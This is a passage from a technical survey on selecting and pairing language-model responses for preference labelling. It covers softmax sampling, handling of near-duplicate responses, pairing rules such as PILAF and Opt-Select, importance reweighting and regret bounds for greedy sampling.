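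Their remedy weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other labelled response. If three responses sit at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a unit square, their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. A near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) takes most of that response's weight, and the two together have 0.42. They prove that the weighted fit is robust to near-copies, and in the Paris test the three topics' rewards hardly changed.

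This approach requires embedding every response numerically and deciding what counts as the whole space. The theory also assumes many comparisons for each pair, whereas a sampled response usually appears in only one. The team suggests clustering similar responses to get around this. Its case study doesn't measure how common harmful duplicates are in real data, and natural descriptions of Paris may divide less sharply by topic than those in the study. Reweighting can't recover the effort people have already put into comparing paraphrases, so it makes sense to deal with duplicates before anyone reads them.

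### Grouping by meaning before applying the softmax

If only variety of meaning has value, the entropy bonus should apply to the total probability of each meaning. There is then no reason to spread probability among paraphrases, and the Lagrange argument gives a softmax over groups:

1. Sort the candidates into groups with the same meaning.
2. Give each group a score, such as the highest predicted reward among its members.
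3. Draw a group with probability proportional to exp(score/τ).
4. Show the person the group's highest-scoring member.

In the seven-candidate pool, this restores the original probabilities of 0.534, 0.197, 0.197 and 0.072. Subtracting τ ln 4 from the score of each version of A would have the same effect. A large group is more likely to contain an overrated member, so the average score is safer when the scores are noisy.

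Methods for the sorting step come from research on detecting when language models make things up. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes the standard measure, semantic entropy, which sums the probabilities of responses with the same meaning and takes the entropy of the totals. *SENECA* (2026) groups responses by meaning using a procedure that Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023. A small language model checks whether one response, read together with the prompt, implies another. Two responses belong together if each implies the other. The program adds each response in turn to a matching group, or starts a new group if none matches.

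*HEDGE* (2025), which deals with questions about images, describes this approach and another that needs less computation. The second converts each response to an embedding and links pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Checking every pair for implication in both directions takes 240 runs of the small model for 16 candidates and 9,900 for 100, while embeddings need only one run per candidate. But similarity is a cruder test, because "the drug is safe" and "the drug is unsafe" may have similar embeddings. Linking can also group responses that differ, because if the first resembles the second and the second resembles the third, all three end up together even when the first and third are not similar.

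Even a perfect judge would not settle how to group answers. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical question answering, used GPT-5-mini to group answers by clinical meaning and notes that several groupings can be valid, depending on phrasing and level of abstraction. Two answers that recommend different drugs of the same class might form one group or two. The team checked 50 clusters by hand and did no larger validation. For collecting feedback, the right grouping also depends on what the labels are for. A developer who wants to train tone would lose the useful comparisons by merging a blunt answer with a tactful one.

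Grouping also discards information about how often each answer occurs. If 15 candidates give one answer and a single unusual candidate gives another with the same predicted reward, the grouped rule shows the unusual answer half the time. Selection then no longer approximates the tilted distribution, which would keep it close to the base model.

### Adding a bonus for dissimilarity

A softer remedy leaves every candidate in the pool and raises the scores of those that differ from the rest. The role-selection score of Wang and colleagues works this way. Adapted to responses, with a temperature, their formula is

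$$p_i \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r_i + \alpha\, \bar d_i}{\tau}\right)$$

where d̄ᵢ is one minus the average similarity between candidate i and the others, and α sets the size of the bonus.

Suppose two candidates have a dissimilarity of 0 if they are paraphrases and 1 if they differ in meaning. In the seven-candidate pool, each version of A differs from three of the other six candidates, so its average dissimilarity is 0.5. B, C and D each differ from all six others, so their average is 1. The table shows the result at τ = 1.

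| Pool and rule | A's meaning | B and C, each | D | Entropy over meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four candidates, ordinary softmax | 0.534 | 0.197 | 0.072 | 1.16 |
| Seven candidates, ordinary softmax | 0.821 | 0.076 | 0.028 | 0.65 |
| Seven candidates, dissimilarity bonus with α = 1 | 0.736 | 0.112 | 0.041 | 0.85 |
| Seven candidates, grouped softmax | 0.534 | 0.197 | 0.072 | 1.16 |

An α of 2.77 would match the grouped rule. The bonus doesn't require the developer to decide which responses share a meaning, but the developer has to choose α in units of reward, and retraining the reward model can change those units. The bonus also cannot exceed α, however many duplicates there are, so with 97 versions of A in a pool of 100, α would have to be 4.7 to match the grouped rule. A larger α can make incoherent responses more likely to be selected, because they are dissimilar to everything else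 and earn the full bonus.

Wang and colleagues' results are encouraging about variety in general but don't test this rule. They had models propose roles with conflicting views, then used the formula to select among those roles. For each role, they sampled several lines of reasoning and kept the most consistent answer. They combined the reasoning from three roles into each training example. In a pilot, adding more than three roles had brought fewer new opinions. They fine-tuned the models on 2,700 such examples, then trained them further with a reward for accuracy and varied language.

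Across four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, average accuracy was 10.6 points higher than with ordinary step-by-step prompting. In the results section, 7.5 of those points come from the fine-tuning and 3.1 from the later training, but the figures in the introduction are 8.3 and 6.6. On a set of questions about global opinion, the number of distinct opinions per response rose from 1 to 1.91 after fine-tuning and to 2.07 after both stages. The team did not compare the formula with choosing roles at random, and it edited the roles by hand, so we don't know how much the dissimilarity term contributed.

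### Choosing a subset by embedding distance and reward

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2025), in *AMPO*, tested selection more directly. Their method trains a language model on one good response and several bad ones per prompt, and the question is which bad ones to include. The team sampled 32 responses to each prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, and scored them with a separate reward model. The top scorer was always the good example. They compared three ways to choose the k bad ones:

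- Bottom-k takes the k lowest scores.
- Coreset selection sorts the response embeddings into k clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre and recomputes the centres. It then takes the lowest-scoring response from each cluster.
- Opt-Select chooses the set S that minimises the weighted distance from every response to its nearest chosen one.

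The cost that Opt-Select minimises is

$$\sum_i e^{\bar r - r_i}\, \min_{j \in S} \lVert \phi_i - \phi_j \rVert$$

where r̄ is the average score and φ is the embedding. Low-scoring responses have large weights, so each of them should have a chosen response nearby. Gupta and colleagues prove that this choice maximises expected reward if pushing one response's probability to zero also pushes down that of its neighbours, in proportion to their closeness.

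| Training examples | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.4% | 26.9% | 7.93 |
| Best and worst response only | 47.6% | 34.6% | 7.51 |
| Bottom-k | 50.8% | 35.3% | 8.11 |
| Coreset | 52.4% | 39.4% | 8.12 |
| Opt-Select | 51.6% | 37.9% | 7.96 |

All three benchmarks test how well a model follows open-ended instructions. Compared with bottom-k, clustering added 4.1 points on Arena-Hard, which has 500 technical questions, and 1.6 points on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 questions. The smaller gain could easily be due to chance, and the MT-Bench scores are practically equal. The simple clustering method also beat the one with the optimality proof on every benchmark, so the assumption behind the proof may not describe real training well.

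Both diversity methods need an embedding of each of the 32 responses. Opt-Select also needs an integer program, an optimisation over yes-or-no choices that becomes slow for large pools. A faster search swaps one response at a time until no swap helps, and the objective it minimises ends up at most five times the optimum.

This experiment treated the reward model's scores as the truth, and no person read the pairs. The results therefore show that varied negative examples help to train a language model, but not that varied pairs help to train a reward model. A developer collecting human feedback could keep the clustering step and apply a softmax to the clusters' scores instead of taking the worst response from each cluster. This would be the grouped rule, using embeddings instead of judgements about meaning to form the groups.

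### Answers that never enter the pool

All of these remedies change the probabilities of responses the base model has already written. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) defines coverage as the probability that a pre-trained model gives to high-quality responses, and shows that coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-n and later training to succeed. Pre-training is usually measured by how well a model predicts text on average, which can be a poor measure of coverage.

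Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured what is missing from typical candidate pools. They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between responses to everyday prompts. The team had generated the responses with language models and hand-picked some to contrast traditional with secular values and security with self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. The team then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, sampling sets of four English responses at temperature 1. Only 15% of the sets contained a response with traditional values, and 30% contained one that emphasised security.

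Some people who write "I'm struggling with a loss" want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, no selection temperature will produce a comparison that reveals this difference in preference. Feature coverage can't help either, because religious content has zero variance in the labelled data.

A larger pool helps only with answers that are rare but possible. If every prompt had the same chance of a traditional response, the 15% figure for four samples would rise to 48% for 16 samples and 98% for 100. But the chance surely differs between prompts and is close to zero on some, so the gains would be smaller. Raising the decoding temperature does not reliably widen the range of values. Zhang and colleagues compared temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 and found no consistent increase, even though the wording became more random.

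Asking for variety worked much better. The team told a single model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" in one output, so that each response could differ from those before it. The instruction didn't mention tradition or security, but the share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a response about security rose from 30% to 53%.

The team also tested whether this variety improves learning. They took prompts from PRISM, a preference dataset, and built three versions of the candidate responses: independent samples from one model, independent samples from 21 models, and sets that one model wrote together. GPT-4o chose the response that better expressed a given value. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o compared the resulting models with the original on that value. Models trained on either set of independent samples won only about half the time,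 while those trained on the jointly written sets won around 70–90% of the time. Using the same judge for the labels and the final scores makes the comparison between datasets fair, but it doesn't show how people would rate the results. On 120 hand-labelled comparisons, the judge matched the labels 86% of the time for traditional and secular values and 78% of the time for security and self-expression.

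Candidates written together are not independent samples from the base model, so their frequencies don't indicate what a trained model would produce, and the results that link softmax selection to the tilted distribution no longer apply. The developer also has to know what sort of variety to request, since prompting for varied values may not make the technical approaches more varied. Zhang and colleagues compromised when they collected their dataset of 233,319 human comparisons, showing three jointly written responses and one ordinary sample on the first turn of each conversation.

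## Choosing two responses to compare

The softmax rule picks one response, but a comparison needs two. Running the rule twice is wasteful, because two independent draws from the four candidates at τ = 1 land on the same response 37% of the time. A developer can avoid this by drawing without replacement: draw one response, remove it from the pool, and apply the softmax to the rest. Either member of the pair can come first, so the probability of showing i and j together is

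$$P(\{i,j\}) = p_i\,\frac{p_j}{1-p_i} + p_j\,\frac{p_i}{1-p_j}$$

The pair A–B has a probability of 0.36, the sum of 0.23 for drawing A first and 0.13 for drawing B first. A–C also has a probability of 0.36, A–D has 0.12, B–C has 0.10, and B–D and C–D have 0.03 each.

A program can get the same probabilities by adding Gumbel noise to each predicted reward once and taking the two highest totals. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them*, call this the Gumbel-Top-k trick and prove that it works for any number of draws. The race that explained a single draw, in which candidate i arrives at rate wᵢ = exp(r̂ᵢ/τ), also explains the second. Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so after candidate i arrives first, the others still arrive at their original rates. Candidate j therefore arrives next with probability wⱼ/(Z − wᵢ), the same as if the program had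 removed i and drawn again.

Summing over every order becomes slow for larger sets, since eight responses have 40,320 orders. *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (2020) replaces that sum with a single integral.

Drawing pairs weakens the effect of the temperature, because A can fill only one of the two places. At τ = 1, A appears in 84% of pairs and D in 19%. At τ = 0.25, D appears in about one in 3,100 single draws but about one in 110 pairs. As τ approaches zero, the rule always pairs A with B or C.

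### How much one comparison can teach

The softmax objective favors responses with higher predicted reward, but how much we learn from a person's answer depends on both responses in the pair. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. One measure of how much we learn is the variance of the answer, which is p(1 − p) if the better response wins with probability p. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this variance is 0.25 at a reward gap of 0, 0.20 at 1 and 0.10 at 2. By this measure, B–C is the best pair in the pool.

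But two paraphrases of A also have a gap of 0, and a choice between them teaches almost nothing. An unpredictable answer is informative only if it depends on something the reward model still has to learn. Shen and colleagues capture both conditions with Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data determine an unknown quantity. If reward is a weighted sum of features φ, one comparison contributes

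$$p(1-p)\,(\phi_i - \phi_j)(\phi_i - \phi_j)^\top$$

The variance of a person's choice between two responses is multiplied by a term that grows with the difference in the responses' features and is zero for paraphrases. If one response is correct but unclear and the other is clear but wrong, the choice is hard to predict and the features differ, so people's choices show how much they value correctness relative to clarity.

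When one part of the formula is large, the other is often small, because responses with very different features tend to have different rewards. Suppose two responses differ only in the amount of one property, and each unit of it adds one unit of reward. If the amounts differ by x, the comparison gives x²p(1 − p) of information about the property's value, where p is the probability that the rater prefers the first response.

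| Reward gap | Chance that the better response wins | Variance of the answer | Information about the property's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.09 |

The information peaks at a gap of about 2.4, so a fairly lopsided comparison can teach more than an even one.

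The same formula can test whether high-scoring responses make better pairs. If the four predicted rewards are correct and the reward model scores responses only by correctness and clarity, softmax pairs at τ = 1 need about 7% more labels than random pairs to estimate the value of correctness equally well. If the reward model instead had to learn a separate score for every response, softmax pairs would need about 32% fewer labels to measure the gap between A and B, but twice as many to measure the gap between A and D. Real reward models fall between these two cases. Favouring high reward therefore mainly improves accuracy among the top responses, which is useful for best-of-n but a poor choice if the reward model also has to recognise bad responses.

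Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on two datasets, using three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Rules based on Fisher information performed best. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) also found random pairs inefficient when labels were scarce. Their best method combined a Swiss tournament, which matches competitors with similar records, with an estimate of how much information each comparison would provide.

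### Differences that people overlook

These calculations assume that people notice the differences between two responses. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden". For example, a fluent answer with a subtle error may be much worse than the other response, yet hurried readers could still split almost evenly between them.

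In Xing's model, an attention multiplier m scales the reward gap before it affects people's choices. Full attention is m = 1, and at m = 0 the answer does not depend on the gap. An answer carries m²p(1 − p) of information about the true gap, where p is the probability of picking the better response. With a gap of 2 and m = 0.1, people pick the better response 55% of the time, and each answer carries about 42 times less information than with full attention. A rule that favors pairs with even splits could use many of its comparisons on such pairs. Selection alone cannot solve this problem, which requires more reading time, better tools or more expert readers.

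Uneven attention also makes the fitted rewards depend on which pairs people see, even with unlimited labels. Xing gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. A small majority prefers the best response to each of the others, but a much larger majority prefers the middle response to the worst because that difference is easier to notice. The majority is right about every pair, but when the three pairs appear equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the middle response first because its clear win over the worst one inflates its score.

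Choosing pairs by softmax would prevent the reversal in this case. At τ = 1, with correct scores, 70% of the pairs would compare the best response with the middle one, and the fit would rank them correctly. This modestly supports favouring high reward, because the fit then follows people's direct choices between the top responses. Human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models, contained cycles of preference too large to be sampling noise. Uneven attention is one possible cause of such cycles, which no single set of scores can reproduce.

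### Drawing the two responses differently

Drawing both responses from a low-temperature softmax produces many pairs of good responses with similar scores. Several methods use a different rule to choose each response, to increase the contrast between them.

- **Two temperatures.** One response comes from a low-temperature softmax and the other from a high-temperature one. Developers can also vary the decoding temperature when generating candidates, as Meta did for Llama 2.
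- **Trained model and base model.** One response comes from the current trained model and the other from the model it started from. This pairing also appears in theoretical work on regret, the reward lost while learning. In a candidate pool, the closest equivalent is to draw one response with the softmax and the other at random.
- **Top against bottom.** The highest-scoring response faces the lowest-scoring one.

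The table shows the resulting pair probabilities in the example, always without replacement.

| Rule | A–B and A–C, each | A–D | B–C | B–D and C–D, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at random | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Both from the softmax at τ = 1 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| One at τ = 0.5, then one at τ = 2 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| One at τ = 1, then one at random | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
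| Top against bottom | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Using two temperatures instead of the ordinary softmax raises the share of pairs that include A from 84% to 89%, and the share that include D from 19% to 23%. Pairing the top response with the bottom one gives the largest contrast but never compares A with B, so the labels cannot directly correct a mistake about which of those two is better.

### PILAF

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, derive a pairing rule from the goal of training. They use direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the probabilities of the language model π themselves imply a reward

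$$\hat r(y) = \tau \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where π_ref is the starting model and τ is the weight of the KL penalty. PILAF then defines two variants of the current model, one tilted towards this reward and one tilted away from it:

$$\pi^+(y) \propto \pi(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)}, \qquad \pi^-(y) \propto \pi(y)\,e^{-\hat r(y)}$$

For some prompts the method draws one response from each variant, and for the rest it draws both from π. In the theoretical version, the share of pairs drawn from the two variants is Z⁺Z⁻/(1 + Z⁺Z⁻), where Z⁺ and Z⁻ are the sums that normalise the variants.

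PILAF also uses two temperatures. The current model is the tilted distribution at temperature τ for its own implied reward. Multiplying this distribution by exp(r̂) lowers the temperature to τ/(1 + τ), and multiplying it by exp(−r̂) raises the temperature to τ/(1 − τ). At τ = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the two temperatures are 0.091 and 0.111, so the variants differ only slightly.

The argument for this rule compares two gradients, the directions in which training would move the model's parameters. To increase true reward minus the KL penalty, each pair should push in proportion to the error in its predicted gap, Δr − Δr̂. The DPO loss instead pushes in proportion to the error in the predicted probability:

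$$\sigma(\Delta r) - \sigma(\Delta \hat r) \approx \sigma'(\Delta \hat r)\,(\Delta r - \Delta \hat r)$$

Here σ′ is the slope of the logistic function, which equals p(1 − p). With pairs drawn from the current model, an error at a predicted gap of 2 therefore counts only 42% as much as the same error at a gap of 0. PILAF shows each pair in proportion to

$$\frac{\pi(y_a)\,\pi(y_b)}{\sigma'(\hat r_a - \hat r_b)}$$

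which cancels the slope. The two gradients then point in the same direction, apart from an error that depends on the square of Δr − Δr̂. The bound on this error also contains the factor 1 + e^{2R}, where R is the largest possible reward in absolute value. That factor is about 56 at R = 2 but 22,000 at R = 5, so the guarantee is strongest when rewards are small and the predictions are already good.

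In the running example, suppose the starting model gives A, B, C and D equal probability and training at τ = 1 has produced the usual softmax. One variant then has a temperature of 0.5 and picks A 78% of the time, while the other picks all four responses with equal probability. Among pairs of different responses, A–D makes up 21% of PILAF's pairs and 12% of those drawn independently from the current model.

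The practical version approximates Z⁺ and Z⁻ as 1, so half the pairs come from the tilted variants. It also applies the tilt at each token by combining the two models' logits, the scores that a language model turns into next-token probabilities. The combined logits are (1 + τ) times the current model's minus τ times the starting model's for π⁺, and (1 − τ) times the current model's plus τ times the starting model's for π⁻. Like a decoding temperature, this per-token adjustment does not exactly reproduce a tilt over whole responses.

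Feng and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, using prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A separate reward model chose between the responses in place of people and graded the results. In the iterative experiment, the program labelled a full batch of pairs before training on them. All four methods started from the same model, which had already gone through one round of training.

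| Method | Reward | KL from the starting model | Reward − 0.1 × KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the current model | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 |
| Best against worst of 8 | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 |
| Current model and starting model | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 |

PILAF matched the other methods' final rewards about halfway through training, and Feng and colleagues calculate from this that it saves over 40% of labelling and computing costs. The labelling figure assumes that a smaller batch of labels would have produced the same learning curve. Generating a PILAF pair takes 1.5 times as much computation as generating an ordinary pair, because the tilted variants require running two models, so using 40% fewer pairs reduces the computation for generation by only about 10%. This matters little if human labels are the main expense.

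In a second experiment, the program collected new labels at every training step. PILAF's reward advantage over ordinary sampling shrank to 0.08 (−4.88 against −4.96), but its KL divergence was lower (15.4 against 21.5). The method that paired the current and starting models also used a modified loss, so its results do not isolate the effect of the pairing. Neither experiment involved human choices.

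### Accepting or rejecting candidates

Rejection sampling is an older way to draw from a softmax without computing Z. In work on language models the term often means best-of-n, but Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, used it in the statistical sense. The program considers candidates one at a time and accepts each with probability

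$$e^{(\hat r_i - r_{\max})/\tau}$$

where r_max is the highest predicted reward among those not yet accepted. In the example at τ = 1, the program always accepts A when it comes up, accepts B or C 37% of the time, and accepts D 14% of the time. If it picks candidates to consider at random, an accepted response is an exact softmax draw. The published code instead makes passes through a list, which comes close to the softmax only when the pool is large.

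Liu and colleagues generated 64 candidates per prompt, accepted eight and paired them. They labelled the pairs with a reward model trained on human comparisons, then used them to train a language model with 770 million parameters. They tested temperatures of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on a summarisation task, and 0.5 worked best. When the model was trained with the standard DPO loss, a language-model judge preferred its summaries to the reference summaries 71.9% of the time, compared with 68.8% when training used all 64 candidates.

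Human raters also preferred the model trained on softmax-selected data. Asked to choose the best of three summaries, they picked that model's summary 48% of the time, compared with 10% for the model trained on ordinary samples and 21% for the model trained on the original human comparisons. For dialogue, the shares were 31%, 22% and 15%, respectively. However, people judged only the finished models and did not label the selected pairs.

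Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ada-RS*, apply a similar rule to pairs. If Δᵢⱼ is the reward gap between two responses, the program accepts the pair with probability

$$e^{(\Delta_{ij} - \Delta_{\max})/\tau}$$

The result is a softmax over gaps instead of scores. In the example at τ = 1, A–D would make up 38% of accepted pairs, each pair with a gap of 1 would make up 14%, and B–C would make up 5%.

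The team used wide-gap selection to teach the language model Qwen3-8B when it could skip step-by-step reasoning on simulated shopping requests. The reward combined task success with a penalty for long reasoning and used no human preferences. The full method chose the correct action 89% of the time while reasoning on only 6% of requests. Without an extra loss term that kept the preferred responses likely, accuracy fell to 64% and the model reasoned every time, so wide-gap selection alone was not enough to make training stable.

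### How weak the weaker response should be

A larger pool contains more extreme responses, so pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest gives a larger reward gap. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) generated up to 200 responses per prompt, scored them with a reward model, and used DPO to train four language models on the best and worst. Performance eventually stalled or declined as the number of responses grew.

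To find better pairs, they picked seven points in each prompt's score distribution: the minimum, the maximum, the mean μ, and the points one and two standard deviations σ above and below the mean. They trained a separate model on each of the 21 possible pairings. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2.

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Length-controlled win rate |
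|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Minimum | 43.1% |
| Maximum | μ − 2σ | 48.1% |
| μ + 2σ | μ − 2σ | 48.2% |
| μ + 2σ | μ + σ | 34.6% |
| Maximum | μ + 2σ | 25.9% |

The best choice of rejected response usually had a low score, but not the lowest available. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one gave the lowest training loss but not the best models, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as a sign of overfitting. Pairs with a small gap in score did poorly, whether both responses were strong or both weak. The lowest win rate, 25.4%, came from using the response at μ − 2σ as the preferred one and the minimum as the rejected one. The team suggests that a model struggles to learn from two responses with such similar scores.

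Their practical rule pairs the best of all n responses with the worst of five chosen at random. With this rule, performance generally improved as n grew, though it levelled off or dipped slightly for some models. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, but if scores follow a normal distribution, it averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. The exact position of the lower-scoring response may therefore matter less than avoiding extremes.

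Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested pairing rules for both language models and reward models in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. The candidate responses came from 30 language models of different sizes, and another language model judged them. They trained the same eight-billion-parameter model on each dataset, once with DPO and once as a reward model. The gains in the table are relative to that model before training, on a scale from 0 to 1.

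| Rule | Gain after DPO | Gain as a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Two responses that each look best (double Thompson sampling) | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Best against worst, according to the judge | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| One that looks best against one that looks worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Always a large model against a small one | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Double Thompson sampling uses the reward model's uncertainty to draw two plausible sets of scores, then takes the top response under each. This often pairs two strong answers, as a low-temperature softmax does, and it did worse than random selection on both measures. DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 wide-gap pairs produced better models than DPO on 60,000 random pairs. The advantage was much smaller for reward models, and Melikidze and colleagues suggest that variety matters more than a difference in quality when training them. The last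 row supports this explanation, since always comparing the same two models gave the best DPO result but by far the worst reward model.

The results favour drawing one response at a low temperature and the other at a much higher one. One response in each pair is then likely to be good, and the two are less often nearly equal in quality. However, the experiment did not include plain softmax selection, and candidates from a single base model would differ less in quality than candidates from 30 models. A developer who mainly wants to rank excellent responses correctly would still need some A–B pairs.

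### Reweighting pairs after people have labelled them

A developer who records each pair's selection probability can later adjust the data to represent a different distribution. The program multiplies the loss for each comparison by

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{target probability of the pair}}{\text{probability with which the rule selected it}}$$

On average, the weighted loss equals the loss on pairs from the target distribution. The target might be random pairs, or the pairs a newly trained model would produce, as in the experiment by Ackermann and colleagues. The program has to record the probabilities when it selects the pairs, because retraining the reward model changes the scores.

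Weighting helps when the reward model cannot fit every response well and has to be most accurate on those in the target distribution. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the reward model is flexible enough, unweighted training with enough data finds the right rewards for any response pairs that the data connect, and weights only add noise.

Small selection probabilities make the weights unstable. Suppose the target is uniform over the six pairs in the example. At τ = 1, the softmax selects B–D on 3% of draws, so each B–D comparison gets a weight of 5. At lower temperatures, the pair is rarer and its weight is much larger. The effective sample size, a standard measure of the resulting loss of precision, is the number of comparisons divided by the average squared weight.

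| τ | Weight of a B–D comparison | Effective size of 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 426 |
| 0.5 | 52 | 52 |
| 0.25 | 14,000 | 0.2 |

At τ = 0.25, most sets of 1,000 comparisons contain no B–D pair, and a B–D pair dominates any set that contains one. Top-against-bottom pairing is even worse because it gives most pairs a probability of zero, so raters never compare them and weighting cannot recover the missing answers.

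Kool and colleagues had a similar problem when they used draws without replacement to estimate the average quality of a translation model's output. Their weighted estimate was correct on average but varied widely between samples. Dividing the weights by their sum made it much more stable but introduced a small bias, which disappears as the sample grows to include every possible output. Normalising the weights cannot supply information about pairs missing from the data.

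A more reliable remedy is to choose some pairs at random from the start. If one query in ten uses a random pair, no weight in the example can exceed 10, and the effective size of 1,000 comparisons at τ = 0.25 rises from 0.2 to 162.

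## Theoretical guarantees for learning from softmax samples

Random pairs use up part of the labelling budget, and they would be unnecessary if softmax selection gathered enough information by itself. The simplest version is plug-in softmax sampling, which puts the current reward estimate into the softmax formula and gives no bonus to responses whose reward is uncertain. Some theory papers call it greedy sampling. Greedy rules are known to fail sometimes in bandit problems, where a learner finds the best of several options by trial and error. One unlucky early result can make a good option look bad, and a rule that always picks the apparent best may never try it again. Recent theorems show that plug-in softmax sampling avoids this problem, but the guarantees weaken steeply as the temperature falls.

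### Two kinds of regret

The theorems mostly use regularised regret, which adds up the value lost over T rounds by comparing each round's sampling distribution πₜ with the best distribution for reward minus a KL penalty:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\big], \qquad J(\pi) = E_\pi[r] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here r is the true reward, π₀ is the base model and π\* is the tilted distribution for r. Each term equals τ KL(πₜ ‖ π\*), by the identity used to derive the softmax's shortfall. The older measure compares each round with a policy that always gives the single best response.

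The two measures can rank selection rules in opposite orders. Suppose the base model produces A, B, C and D equally often, their predicted rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0 are correct, and τ = 1. Over 1,000 rounds, always showing A has no regret by the older measure but a regularised regret of about 630, while the softmax has no regularised regret but a regret of about 540 by the older measure.

Regularised regret suits a developer who values variety, but it measures the quality of the sampling distribution, not the accuracy of the reward model. If a response is rare under both πₜ and π\*, a large error in its score adds almost nothing to the regret.

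### Why plug-in sampling keeps visiting every response

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, analyse the following loop:

1. For a new prompt, sample one response from the tilted distribution for the current reward estimate and another from the base model.
2. Ask a person which is better.
3. Refit the reward model to all the comparisons so far and use the new estimate in the next round.

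Their key observation takes two lines to prove. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then exp(r̂/τ) lies between 1 and exp(1/τ). The normalising constant Z is an average of such terms, so it lies in the same range. Therefore

$$e^{-1/\tau} \le \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} \le e^{1/\tau}$$

for every response y. This holds for the true reward and for any estimate of it, however wrong. At τ = 1, a response that the base model writes once in 100 attempts still comes up at least once in about 270. An underrated response therefore keeps appearing, and people's choices can correct its score.

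Wu and colleagues prove that regret then grows in proportion to log T. In ordinary bandit problems, the worst-case regret of even the best methods grows like √T. Increasing T from 10,000 rounds to a million multiplies √T by ten but log T by only 1.5.

The regret in this theorem includes only the reward lost on the response from the tilted distribution, not any reward lost on the base-model response that people also see in every pair.

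Wu and colleagues also ran a small simulation with six possible responses at τ = 1. They compared plug-in sampling with optimistic rules, which add a bonus to the estimated reward of uncertain responses. Regret grew at a similar rate under both, but plug-in sampling had slightly higher total regret.

### How the temperature enters the bound

The bound in that theorem includes the eluder dimension, which measures roughly how often a new observation can still surprise a learner who has fitted all the earlier ones. It can be very large for flexible reward models. In *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, Wang and colleagues remove it. With N candidate reward functions, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

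$$\text{Regret}(T) \le c\,\frac{1}{\tau}\, e^{2/\tau} \log T \,\log\frac{NT}{\delta}$$

for some constant c. The proof is easiest to follow when each round shows one response and reveals a noisy version of its reward:

1. The regret in round t is at most 1/τ times the average squared error of the reward estimate. The average is over a softmax whose rewards lie somewhere between the estimated and the true ones.
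2. The estimate fits the past data well, so its squared errors over all earlier rounds add up to at most a constant times log(NT/δ). The earlier responses came from different softmaxes, but each of those is within a factor of exp(1/τ) of the base model, so any two are within exp(2/τ) of each other. The average squared error in round t is therefore at most exp(2/τ) log(NT/δ)/(t − 1), up to a constant.
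3. Adding up 1/(t − 1) over all rounds gives about log T.

With comparisons in place of revealed rewards, the bound has the same form under the Bradley–Terry model.

| τ, for rewards between 0 and 1 | Largest ratio to the base model, exp(1/τ) | Largest ratio between two softmaxes, exp(2/τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 55 |
| 0.25 | 55 | 3,000 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 5 × 10⁸ |

Only the ratio of the reward range to τ matters. The running example has a range of 2, so τ = 1 there corresponds to the row for 0.5.

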